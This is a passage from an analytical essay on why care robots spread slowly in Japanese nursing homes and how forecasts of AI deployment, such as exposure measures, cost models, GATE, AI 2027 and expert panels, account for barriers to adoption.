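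The results have also changed between versions. Stanford HAI's *The Impact of Robots on Staffing in Nursing Homes* (2020), an announcement of a talk on the research, described an analysis that used the same year's data and also used subsidies as an instrument. It reported little effect on overall staffing and higher turnover among regular care workers. The 2021 version by Eggleston and colleagues found more care workers and nurses, fewer retention problems and lower monthly pay for regular nurses, perhaps because they worked fewer night hours. In the 2026 version, the link with turnover is negative but not statistically significant. Researchers often revise their models for good reasons, but an estimate that changes from little effect to 26% is not a secure basis for a forecast.

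The devices were also early models. In 2017, 14.9% of the homes had monitoring devices, 7.7% had transfer aids and 2.8% had communication robots. The main estimate doesn't distinguish between a home with one robotic suit and a home with sensors on every bed, so it can't show which device produced the effect, and it is even weaker evidence about the machines on sale in 2026.

Most homes could legally have cut staff after buying robots, so the law alone doesn't explain why they kept their workers. It allows up to three residents per care worker or nurse, and the special nursing homes in the study averaged 1.2. That comparison exaggerates the margin, because the study counted heads and the law counts full-time equivalents. But the ministry's full-time-equivalent figures still put the average home well above the minimum.

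The staff shortage is a better explanation for why robots did not displace workers. In late 2025 the Welfare and Medical Service Agency, a public lender, surveyed 935 special nursing homes. *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) reports that 64.0% were short of staff, by an average of 5.5 people. A short-staffed home can use any time robots save to cover empty posts before it has to consider dismissing anyone. The finding may therefore not apply where workers are plentiful.

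### The later panel study

In a second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) followed homes over time, using surveys from early 2020 and 2022 that recorded which robots each home had and which tasks the robots did. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they report that having 10% more robots was associated with having about 0.3% more care workers. Homes averaged 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and having twice as many was associated with having about 1.2 more care workers or nurses.

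These numbers are much easier to believe than 12 extra workers, though one study covers having any robots and the other covers having more of them. The panel study also found that fewer employees left as homes adopted more robots, and that the link with employment was strongest for monitoring robots and non-regular workers. Homes with more robots used fewer restraints and had fewer cases of bed sores. Robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls, presumably because frail people tried to do more.

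The panel study does not show that robots caused these changes. Monitoring and transfer robots were also associated with more residents, more revenue and longer waiting lists, so growing, popular homes may have bought robots and hired staff at the same time. The study period also included the Covid-19 pandemic, which affected staffing and visits. Together, the two studies are decent evidence against large job losses in Japanese nursing homes, but weak evidence that buying a robot creates jobs.

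### Do robots deskill care work?

Wright argues that robots could deskill care work, so that it needs less training or judgement. If machines lift residents, lead their exercises and keep them company, the worker's job may shrink to fetching, starting and cleaning the machines. Care homes could then hire people with less training and less fluent Japanese, including migrants. Wright therefore thinks the use of robots and migrant workers may grow together, although politicians often present robots as an alternative to immigration.

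Lee and colleagues found that as robots took over a larger share of particular tasks, care workers put more effort into "human touch" tasks that support good care, which is closer to the opposite of deskilling. Eggleston and colleagues' estimate for nurses, who need more training than care workers, also points away from deskilling, although it has the same weaknesses as their other results.

The growth in non-regular work fits Wright's argument better, but it is not direct evidence for it. Part-time contracts usually bring fewer benefits and less security, but experienced care workers can hold them too, so a job can get worse without its tasks getting simpler. Neither study measured how much training or judgement the tasks needed, so neither can show whether the work became simpler.

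Some homes are splitting care work into two jobs. In the ministry's 2025 survey, 39.0% of providers employed care assistants, who mostly clean, change beds and prepare meals. Of these providers, 72.7% agreed that this let care workers concentrate on skilled care. The 2024 exception encourages the split by requiring homes to divide up tasks. The split can make qualified workers' jobs more skilled while creating simpler, probably worse-paid ones, so an average across all the jobs would hide both changes.

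Eggleston and colleagues also tested whether robots affect the hiring of foreign workers. In 2017, 20.8% of homes with robots had hired foreign workers, compared with 14.3% of homes without. With the instrument, the estimated effect of robots was −4 percentage points, with a plausible range of about −30 to +22. That range is too wide to show whether robots replace migrants, attract them or make no difference.

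### Foreign care workers

Hiring from abroad is now ordinary in special nursing homes. In the survey that 溝川 reports, 65.1% employed foreign workers in late 2025, up from 44.9% in 2021. The natural log of the odds grew by about 0.21 a year, compared with 0.18 for transfer aids and 0.29 for monitoring devices after 2020. The workers come through several routes:

| Route | Who it is for | Share of foreign workers, 2023 | Share, 2025 |
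|---|---|---|---|
| Specified Skilled Worker (i) | Workers in industries short of labour, since 2019 | 29.8% | 42.5% |
| Technical intern training | Trainees, officially there to learn skills | 26.4% | 19.2% |
| "Care" residence status | People with Japan's national care qualification | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| Student part-time work | Students allowed to work limited hours | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| Economic Partnership Agreements | Candidates from Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam | 11.0% | 6.2% |
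| Permanent residents and others | – | 10.2% | 9.9% |

The number of foreign workers per surveyed home rose from 2.8 in 2023 to 4.1 in 2025. If these homes are typical, Japan's roughly 11,100 special nursing homes employ about 46,000 foreign workers, equal to about 8% of the 570,000 extra workers that the health ministry expects the country to need by 2040. The estimate is rough because only a quarter of the operators replied, and all of them either borrowed from the agency or took part in its regular business survey. It also leaves out every other kind of care provider.

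Unlike a transfer aid, a new worker can do every step of a transfer and then help the next resident to eat. She can also count towards the staffing ratio. A machine never counts as a worker, although it can help a home qualify for a lower minimum. A home near the minimum therefore has a strong reason to spend its money on recruitment.

Recruiting foreign workers also has difficulties. Of the 326 homes without foreign workers, 54.0% cited the cost of housing and qualifications, 48.2% lacked the staff or time to train people, and 41.4% worried about the workers' Japanese. Only 5.8% thought residents would not accept them. Among homes that have employed foreign workers, 95.3% cited extra labour as a benefit, but only 28.3% expected them to stay for long. Eggleston and colleagues note that many of the foreign nurses who passed Japan's national examination between 2008 and 2019 later left the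 country.

The same survey found transfer robots in 25.2% of homes and monitoring devices in 70.6%. Foreign workers are far more common than transfer robots and about as common as monitoring devices. Large homes are more likely to have both foreign workers and robots, probably because they can spread the cost of training over more people.

This supports Wright's claim that robots have not replaced migration, but not the claim about deskilling. The fastest-growing route is for specified skilled workers, and the share of foreign workers with the full national qualification has held steady as their number has grown. Homes seem to be hiring foreign workers because they can't find enough Japanese ones. In October 2025 there were 4.07 care jobs for every applicant, compared with 1.10 across all occupations.

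### Who asked for the machines?

If managers had forced unwanted machines on their staff, staff resistance could explain why many transfer aids ended up unused. In the ministry's 2025 survey, facilities could give several reasons for getting a device that they still used:

| What prompted the purchase | Transfer and mobility aids | Monitoring devices | Bathing aids | Functional training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
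| Proposal by the facility's managers | 68.3% | 51.1% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| Proposal by care staff | 49.2% | 33.9% | 35.7% | 20.5% |
| A subsidy | 43.7% | 40.4% | 23.0% | 9.2% |
| A maker's sales pitch | 20.6% | 24.9% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Proposal by the operator's executives | 18.3% | 29.6% | 29.9% | 38.6% |

Care staff were more likely to have asked for transfer and mobility aids than for any other device in the table, and executives were less likely to have asked for them. Facilities have abandoned 18.7% of transfer aids, but only 3.5% of functional training devices and 1.8% of sensors. If machines failed because executives ordered them, functional training devices and sensors should have failed most often.

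The table covers only facilities that kept their devices, so it would omit homes where executives chose a lift and staff refused to use it. This is much less of a problem for monitoring devices, because almost every facility that acquired them still uses them. Care staff had not proposed the purchase at about two-thirds of these facilities, yet the devices stayed in use.

Managers may also have filled in most of the forms, and a manager who mentioned an idea at a staff meeting might report it as a joint proposal. Residential facilities must now set up committees on workload and safety, which could give staff a more regular say. In the survey, 75.0% of residential facilities had one. One geriatric health facility had opened its committee to ordinary care staff, but some were too busy to attend.

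## How forecasts of AI deployment treat the barriers

Japanese nursing homes turned down some machines that could do the job, because the machines cost too much or got in the way of other work. Forecasts of AI deployment have to account for such barriers. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil lists how much barriers to adoption matter as one of the main points on which forecasters of AI's effect on jobs disagree. Most of the prominent methods leave out several of these barriers, sometimes with good reason.

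A forecast underweights a barrier if its method leaves the barrier out or gives it too small an effect, and it also predicts more use, or earlier use, than actually happens. Anyone can check the method now, but the prediction can be checked only after the forecast's date has passed.

The condition about errors matters because a barrier can affect a forecast without appearing in it. For example, the curve fitted earlier to the spread of bed sensors doesn't include price as a variable. But high prices had already slowed the purchases used to fit the curve, so a projection from it reflects their effect.

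One way to measure the error is

$$e = \ln\left(\frac{\text{forecast use}}{\text{actual use}}\right)$$

which is positive when the forecast was too high. If a group of forecasters underweights barriers, the average of $e$ should be clearly above zero. A few cases prove little. If forecasts were as likely to be too low as too high, three independent ones would all be too high one time in eight, and six would be one time in 64.

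### Exposure measures

An exposure measure estimates how much of a job AI could do or change. In the best-known early example, *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) used a statistical classifier to give each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. They concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk.

Osborne explains in slides on the research that the probability of automation depends only on the skills a job requires. Three kinds of skill make a job harder to automate: social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation. On the last of these, 80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015) notes that robots could move predictable packages around a warehouse but struggled in cluttered places such as homes.

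Care occupations that need professional training scored very low. A list from the Johner Institut (2015) gives registered nurses a 0.009 probability of automation and physical therapist assistants 0.018. Japan's experience fits these scores so far, since no machine has replaced its nurses. But the scores would not have helped anyone predict which machines nursing homes would buy, because a device such as a bed sensor can spread widely without making a nurse's job automatable.

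Frey and Osborne set out to measure how susceptible jobs are to automation, not when employers would automate them. Their 47% figure accounts for no barrier except capability, so reading it as a forecast of job losses means assuming that employers will use whatever works. Because the figure isn't a forecast of use, it isn't evidence that such forecasts are systematically wrong.

A current successor, *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), estimates how exposed each country's economy is to the most advanced AI and compares this with three measures of adoption. Exposure alone accounts for 77% of the variation between countries in use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, 81% of the variation in OpenAI's usage data, and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who used generative AI in early 2026.

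This is good evidence that a measure can leave out barriers and still help predict adoption. This may be because exposure partly reflects the missing barriers. Rich countries tend to have more office jobs, better internet connections and more money for subscriptions, so a country with high exposure probably also faces lower barriers.

But the result concerns differences between countries, not the overall level of use. If people in every country had used Claude half as much, exposure would have explained the same share of the variation. A forecaster could therefore rank countries correctly and still predict adoption far too early in all of them. Chatbots are also an easy case for adoption, because one person can start using one without asking colleagues to change how they work.

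Exposure leaves out many factors inside a firm. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, lists costs, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance, rules on the use of AI, and whether AI's output is good enough for the next stage of the work. It argues that the largest effects may come from reorganising work, which is hard to infer from exposure. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, found that generative AI had much smaller effects in national labour statistics than in experiments. The review suggests that firms need time to reorganise and invest, and that training needs and company policies delay use.

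### Cost-based models

A cost-based model estimates whether automating a task would be worth the money. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to computer vision tasks, such as checking products for defects. They surveyed workers to estimate how well a system would have to perform each task. They also estimated what kind of system could do so and whether a firm would gain by building and using it.

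Fortune (2024) reports the main result, that only 23% of the pay for tasks exposed to computer vision would be cost-effective to automate, mainly because of the upfront cost. According to The Decoder's *Visual AI may change the job market slower than expected*, 36% of US jobs outside farming include a task that computer vision could automate, but only 8% include one worth automating. Tasks that computer vision could do account for 1.6% of US pay, so those that would be cost-effective to automate account for about 0.4% of US pay (0.23 × 1.6%).

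Adding cost therefore reduced the estimate by about three-quarters. The result is also more useful than a very wide range. *Which Tasks Are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?* (2024), a research brief by the same researchers, criticises a McKinsey forecast that between 4% and 55% of businesses would adopt AI, on the grounds that it is unclear what to conclude from such an imprecise prediction.

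Many firms won't automate a whole task or leave it entirely to people. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, therefore let a firm choose how much of a task to automate. If $W$ is the yearly wage bill for the task, $K(a)$ the yearly cost of a system with accuracy $a$, and $s(a)$ the share of working time it saves, the firm in effect minimises

$$K(a) + W\,[1 - s(a)]$$

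Higher accuracy gets more and more expensive, so the firm should stop when a further improvement would cost more than the wages it saves. An invented example shows how this works for a task that costs $100,000 a year in wages:

| Work that AI saves | Yearly cost of the system | Total cost for one firm | Total cost per firm if ten firms share the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
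| 60% | $20,000 | $60,000 | $42,000 |
| 80% | $35,000 | **$55,000** | $23,500 |
| 95% | $70,000 | $75,000 | **$12,000** |
| 100% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 |

A firm that pays for the system alone should automate 80% of the work. If ten firms share the cost, each should automate 95%.

Li and colleagues estimated the real costs and savings of automating 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts. When each firm builds its own system, the tasks worth automating account for about 11% of the pay for all 420 tasks. That percentage rises sharply when firms across the economy share systems. The 11% and the earlier 23% come from different models, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive.

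Partial automation describes bed sensors well, since the sensor detects that someone is getting up and a worker goes to the room. But the model counts saved time as saved wages, although few homes with sensors have cut their night staff. It also leaves out the work around the task. For a lift such as Hug, this kind of model would include the minutes spent lifting but not those spent fetching the machine, unless someone added them.

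These omissions make automation look more attractive than it is, but others make it look less attractive, so a cost-based estimate of adoption can be too low as well as too high. A model without subsidies would have made sensors look far too expensive for Japanese care homes. It would also miss homes that bought transfer aids to protect their workers' backs rather than to save time.

### Growth models

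Growth models, such as Epoch AI's detailed *GATE* (2025), turn assumptions about AI into estimates of national or world output. In GATE, investment in chips and research produces more computing power, which lets AI do a larger share of all tasks. The number of "digital workers" available for a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount one such worker needs. The extra output then pays for more investment in AI.

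In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner makes all the decisions to maximize people's consumption over time. The planner can assign computing power to any task that AI can do. Nobody has to persuade a manager to buy the system, train the staff or agree new rosters with a union. Epoch AI describes the result as a benchmark for an economy with minimal market frictions, so it isn't suited to forecasting actual deployment.

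The model does include some delays, the most relevant being the time it takes to turn investment into physical capital, such as machines and buildings. This is one year by default, and users can set it anywhere from six months to two years. This delay accounts for the cost of expanding quickly, but not for the weeks when staff are slower while they learn to use a machine.

Tasks that AI cannot do also hold back output. GATE combines the amounts of work done on each task, $T_i$, into a total, $T$:

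$$T = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The default value of $\rho$ is −0.65, so extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of all tasks while physical capital stays the same. At the default settings, output rises by 50% if the displaced workers can't change tasks, and by 95% if they can all move to the remaining tasks. Epoch AI assumes free movement by default, and acknowledges that this may give a relatively aggressive estimate.

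The same formula shows how much barriers to use could matter. Suppose that AI could do a third of all tasks, but employers use it for only half of these, or a sixth of the total:

| Tasks that employers give to AI | Rise in output if workers can't move | Rise in output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 50% | 95% |
| One-sixth | 20% | 35% |

Halving use cuts the gain by more than half, because the tasks that people still perform limit the gain from the automated ones. The result is therefore very sensitive to barriers that GATE doesn't represent.

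It is still hard to say whether GATE is too optimistic overall, because the omissions that Epoch AI lists could bias its forecasts in different directions. Leaving out shortages of training data could make the model predict automation too early, while leaving out technological progress unrelated to AI's direct work on tasks could make it predict too little growth. Epoch AI is considering adding rules that stop AI from taking over certain occupations to later versions. The model also treats physical and mental tasks alike, although AI has made slower progress with physical ones.

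Growth models can include slow adoption. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades once adoption has reached its limit. This forecast could also be wrong, perhaps because AI will come to substantially affect far more than the 40% of GDP that the researchers estimate.

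### Scenarios

A scenario describes a future in which one event leads to the next. The most prominent is *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Its early AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) are unreliable and expensive, yet "many companies find ways to fit AI agents into their workflows". That sentence doesn't explain how the companies do this or how long it takes.

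In the story, AI starts to take jobs and create new ones in late 2026, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, according to a copy of the passage in BMann Consulting's *Article*. But the main events depend little on the wider economy. AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further.

In the first part of the AI 2027 scenario, omitting the barriers is more reasonable than it looks, because the company that builds the system also uses it, its engineers can change their own workflow, and nobody has to wait for a subsidy. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that the group modelled the speed of automation in the wider world only from the point when full superintelligence arrives. Evidence from Japanese nursing homes has little bearing on the first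 part of the scenario but is more relevant to the second, when the systems have to enter workplaces that other people run.

The forecasters, who work at the AI Futures Project, have since revised their methods several times. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their preferred method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If $u_0$ is today's uplift and the gain above 1 doubles every $d$ months, uplift after $t$ months is

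$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a gain (uplift minus 1) that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. On these estimates, the gain grows from 1 to 19 in 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, reaching that point in about May 2028.

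Uplift reflects how well AI fits the engineers' work and how far they trust it, because poor fit or low trust would make them less productive. The trend therefore accounts for these barriers as long as they keep easing at the same rate. Another of the group's methods uses AI companies' revenue, which also depends on what customers are willing to pay for. Neither method shows how large any single barrier is.

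Political barriers are different because the forecasters exclude them on purpose. In August they admitted that they had not been clear about this, and said that their dates now assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their dates are therefore predictions for a world where governments don't intervene. To forecast the real world, a reader would have to add a separate estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

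The latest revision of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November, forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not when it will be deployed.

Scenarios can treat the barriers in more detail. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, fitting AI into complex business processes takes years because companies have to customise it, review its security and train their staff. This covers workflow fit and part of trust, though including more barriers doesn't make a scenario more accurate.

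### Expert panels

Forecasters on a panel give a number and decide for themselves which barriers matter, so the wording of the question is crucial. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is almost entirely about capability. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

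The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel could agree that AGI exists even if no employer used it. A system that costs four times as much as a worker would count, but few employers would buy it to save on wages. The definition also leaves out physical tasks such as lifting residents.

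The institute has also asked about use. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030. Their median forecasts for the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a copy of the question on a forecasting site.

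These forecasts imply that the log odds of AI use at work would rise by about 0.37 a year from 2025 to 2027 and 0.31 a year from 2027 to 2030. In Japanese nursing homes after 2020, the log odds of adoption rose by 0.29 a year for monitoring devices and 0.18 for transfer aids. The forecasts measure working hours and the Japanese figures measure facilities, but the comparison still suggests that the experts expected AI to spread only a little faster than monitoring devices did, and not to be used as soon as it was capable.

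The panel's answers don't show whether the experts were thinking of cost, trust or something else. If the 18% turns out to be too high, it won't be clear from the number alone which barrier they underestimated.

Forecasting surveys don't always separate capability from use, even when their questions appear to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, compares two medians from a large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor." The review describes the later milestone as also requiring economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both. The 69-year gap is therefore an unexplained difference in how people answered similar questions, and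 it doesn't estimate how long deployment takes.

### Which barriers each method includes

In this table, "modelled" means the method represents the barrier separately. "Folded in" means the barrier affects a broader delay, trend or judgement, and "missing" means the method does not represent it.

| Method | Workflow fit | Cost | Trust | Labour politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Missing: the score depends only on skills | Missing | Missing | Missing |
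| *The Jagged Global Economy* | Missing from exposure | Missing from exposure | Missing from exposure | Missing from exposure |
| Svanberg and colleagues | Missing: covers the task, not the work around it | Modelled: cost of the system against pay | Missing, though workers set the required performance | Missing |
| Li and colleagues | Partly modelled: AI and workers share a task | Modelled: cost rises with accuracy | Missing, though experts set the required accuracy | Missing |
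| GATE | Missing: the one-year capital adjustment covers investment only | Modelled: computing power needed per digital worker | Missing: a planner decides | Missing: limits on automating occupations left for later |
| *AI 2027* | Missing: companies "find ways" | Mentioned: the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month | Mentioned: early agents are unreliable | Mentioned: turmoil in the job market |
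| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Folded into coding uplift | Folded into revenue | Folded into coding uplift | Missing: assumes the fastest feasible progress |
| Expert panel, AGI question | Missing | Modelled: at most five times the cost of labour | Missing | Missing |
| Expert panel, working hours | Folded into one number | Folded into one number | Folded into one number | Folded into one number |

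Cost is the only barrier that several methods model directly, understandably, because prices and wages are easy to find, while few people have measured the minutes a new system adds to someone else's job. Almost none of the methods include labour politics. Omitting it would have done little harm to a forecast of which machines Japanese care homes bought, but omitting workflow fit would have done much more.

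### How the forecasts have scored so far

Few forecasts of AI use have passed their target dates, and Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a weakness of the whole field. The best record comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median respondent predicted the results of most capability tests well. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, for example, the forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%.

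The same people greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The log error is ln(16/30.4) = −0.64, whereas underweighting the barriers would make a forecast too high.

Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave the combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but it had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion from the correct figure, which is still far too low. They underestimated revenue even though the group's unusual optimism about AI should have made it more likely than most to overestimate uptake. Half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

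*AI 2027* has also had some of its predictions scored, though by two of its own forecasters. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the numbers they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Most of these numbers concern capability, computing power and money, but a few concern use:

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Use compared with the forecast |
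|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 (2025 survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much higher |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly higher |
| Personal-assistant agents, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | Struggle to get widespread use | Struggled | As predicted |
| AI speeds up AI progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026 (AI Futures Project's model, August 2026) | Less than a 4% chance | Probably about 1.7 times | Probably higher |

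The last outcome is an estimate based on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. If the estimate is right, AI became useful inside a leading AI company much sooner than even the forecasters' most aggressive model predicted.

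The correct prediction about agents shows that forecasters who expect rapid progress can still see that a product will struggle to find users. They were less accurate about public attitudes. The median respondent to the 2025 survey predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advanced technology as the country's most important problem, but 0.625% did. This error concerns public attention rather than use of the technology, but it could matter for anyone who expects public opposition to slow deployment soon.

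The evidence shows that AI forecasters' methods omit barriers, but not yet that these omissions make their forecasts of use too high. In the few cases where errors have been scored, the forecasts were mostly too low. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that AI forecasters systematically underweight barriers.

The record is also far too small to clear them. Two of the four forecasts include OpenAI's revenue for the same year, so they aren't independent. All four cover short periods, while the Japanese forecasts that ran too high often looked several years ahead. AI companies and their paying customers also include many of the people who find the systems easiest to use.

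Revenue is also an incomplete measure of use, much as ownership was for care robots. It rises when existing customers spend more, even if no new workplace adopts the system. It doesn't show which tasks people use AI for, or whether a hospital that pays for 1,000 accounts has changed how anyone works.

Better tests will come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which collected forecasts of how AI will affect the US economy. The participants included 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 highly accurate forecasters (beSpacific, 2026), so researchers should be able to compare the groups' errors. The panel's forecast for working hours will test deployment more directly. A national survey of workers, or a similar study, will determine whether the share reached 8% in 2027. A result well below 8% would be early evidence that the experts gave the barriers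 too little weight, and a result well above it would be evidence that they gave them too much.

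## Whether Japan's experience carries over to advanced AI

The argument for applying Japan's experience to AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Japanese care homes badly needed to save labour, and public money was available for machines.
2. The homes were still slow to take up machines that lift, move or talk to residents.
3. The causes were largely separate from what the machines could do.
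4. Advanced AI will meet the same causes elsewhere.
5. Forecasts that ignore these causes therefore predict widespread use too early.

The facts about Japan are mostly accurate. The argument is weaker when it treats the causes of the stall as separate from the robots' capability, and when it assumes that AI will face the same obstacles. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion applies only to forecasts that ignore these causes entirely, because a trend fitted to past use already reflects them.

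### Need, money and slow uptake

Care homes needed workers, but that did not necessarily create demand for machines. A lift that takes longer than doing the job by hand does not help a home that is five people short.

There was also less public money than the argument implies. Development spending was modest, and the generous purchase subsidies are recent. Larger early subsidies would probably have sold more machines, but machines that waste time would still not have been worth using.

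Japanese care homes do adopt some technology. Nearly half of residential facilities had monitoring devices, such as bed sensors, by autumn 2025. The premise that eldercare robots stalled still holds, because it concerns only machines that lift, move or talk to residents.

But the sensors offer little support for forecasts that AI will transform workplaces within two or three years. They were the programme's main success, yet ownership took ten years to rise from about 6% to 47%, and staffing hardly changed.

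### Would better machines have removed the barriers?

A sceptic could argue that the robots stalled because they were not capable enough. No company sold a robot that could move a resident without a worker, so Japan's experience doesn't show what happens when a fully capable machine goes on sale. Ordinary hoists were also rare, which shows that being able to lift a resident was not enough for wide adoption, but a hoist does only part of the job.

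This objection has force because some of the workflow problems resulted from limited capability. Staff had to fetch Hug and settle the resident on it because the robot could not come when called or position the resident itself. A robot that came to the bedside, moved the resident and put itself away would remove most of the extra work that staff at Sakura complained about.

Even a fully capable robot can use more staff time than manual lifting if a worker has to supervise it. Suppose a robot can do a transfer alone in three minutes, but the home requires a worker to stand by in case something goes wrong. In the morning-shift example, a two-minute manual lift used an average of 2.33 worker-minutes. The robot uses three, so each transfer takes 40 more seconds of staff time. If one worker could safely watch two robots at once, each transfer would use 1.5 worker-minutes, and the home would save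 50 seconds.

Better machines would remove some of the barriers to adoption, but others would remain. Whether a robot saved labour would depend on how far the home trusted it and on who was liable if a resident fell. The home would also still need space for the machine, and it still could not charge more for gentler care. Japan's experience does not show how much delay these remaining barriers would cause.

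### Three explanations of slow adoption

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks adoption is slow mostly because AI lacks the necessary capabilities. His essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* calls talk of a lag in economic diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Patel defended this view by comparing AI with new employees. Hiring people is risky and slow, yet employers do it all the time and pay over $50 trillion a year in wages. An AI system should be easier to take on, because it can read a company's files in minutes, and an employer that has vetted one copy can use as many as it likes. Patel concludes that if firms still prefer people, the AI must be unable to do the job.

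Japanese nursing homes fit this argument well. Many that would not make room for a lift went to great trouble to recruit workers from abroad. They accepted the cost of housing and training them because a new worker, unlike a lift, can do the whole job.

However, the log odds that a home employed foreign workers grew by only about 0.21 a year, more slowly than the log odds that it used bed sensors. The comparison is imperfect because immigration rules limit the supply of workers, and workers count towards the staffing ratio while robots don't. Even so, it suggests that full capability makes employers willing to hire or adopt, but that they may still do so slowly.

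Patel has since changed his mind about when capable AI will arrive, but not about why adoption is slow. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in November he forecast that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Eleven days later, he added that current models are less productive because they still lack basic learning abilities (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). For example, he said that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, even though it can solve famous mathematical problems.

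In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor put much more weight on institutions. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect slow human and organisational change to hold it back more than any lack of capability. They reject the idea that superintelligence would simply remove these bottlenecks. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the framework correct unless there is a break with the past, for example if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Even then, he argues, nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

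Japan's fee schedule, staffing rules and years of official trials all fit this view. But institutions can't fully explain why sensors spread and lifts did not, because the same homes faced the same fees, inspectors and staffing law for both devices. The difference must come largely from the devices and how they fitted the work.

Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive whom Patel interviewed, takes a position between the two. He expects diffusion to be "extremely fast, but not instant". He says AI's capabilities are growing exponentially and its use in the economy is also growing exponentially, with a slight lag. He pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025.

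Amodei attributes the delay to the legal, security and compliance checks a new tool must pass at a large company, and to the need for its leaders to explain the purchase to managers below them. Start-ups therefore adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months before large firms do. He thought AI might match a "country of geniuses" within one or two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after that. He allowed that the revenue could take five years to follow, but doubted it would take that long.

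Amodei has an interest in describing his products as fast-selling, but he has also risked money on the expectation that adoption will lag behind the technology. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead. Amodei said that if the company bought enough to support tenfold annual revenue growth and revenue grew only fivefold, it would go bankrupt. He therefore bought less than his technical forecast alone would justify.

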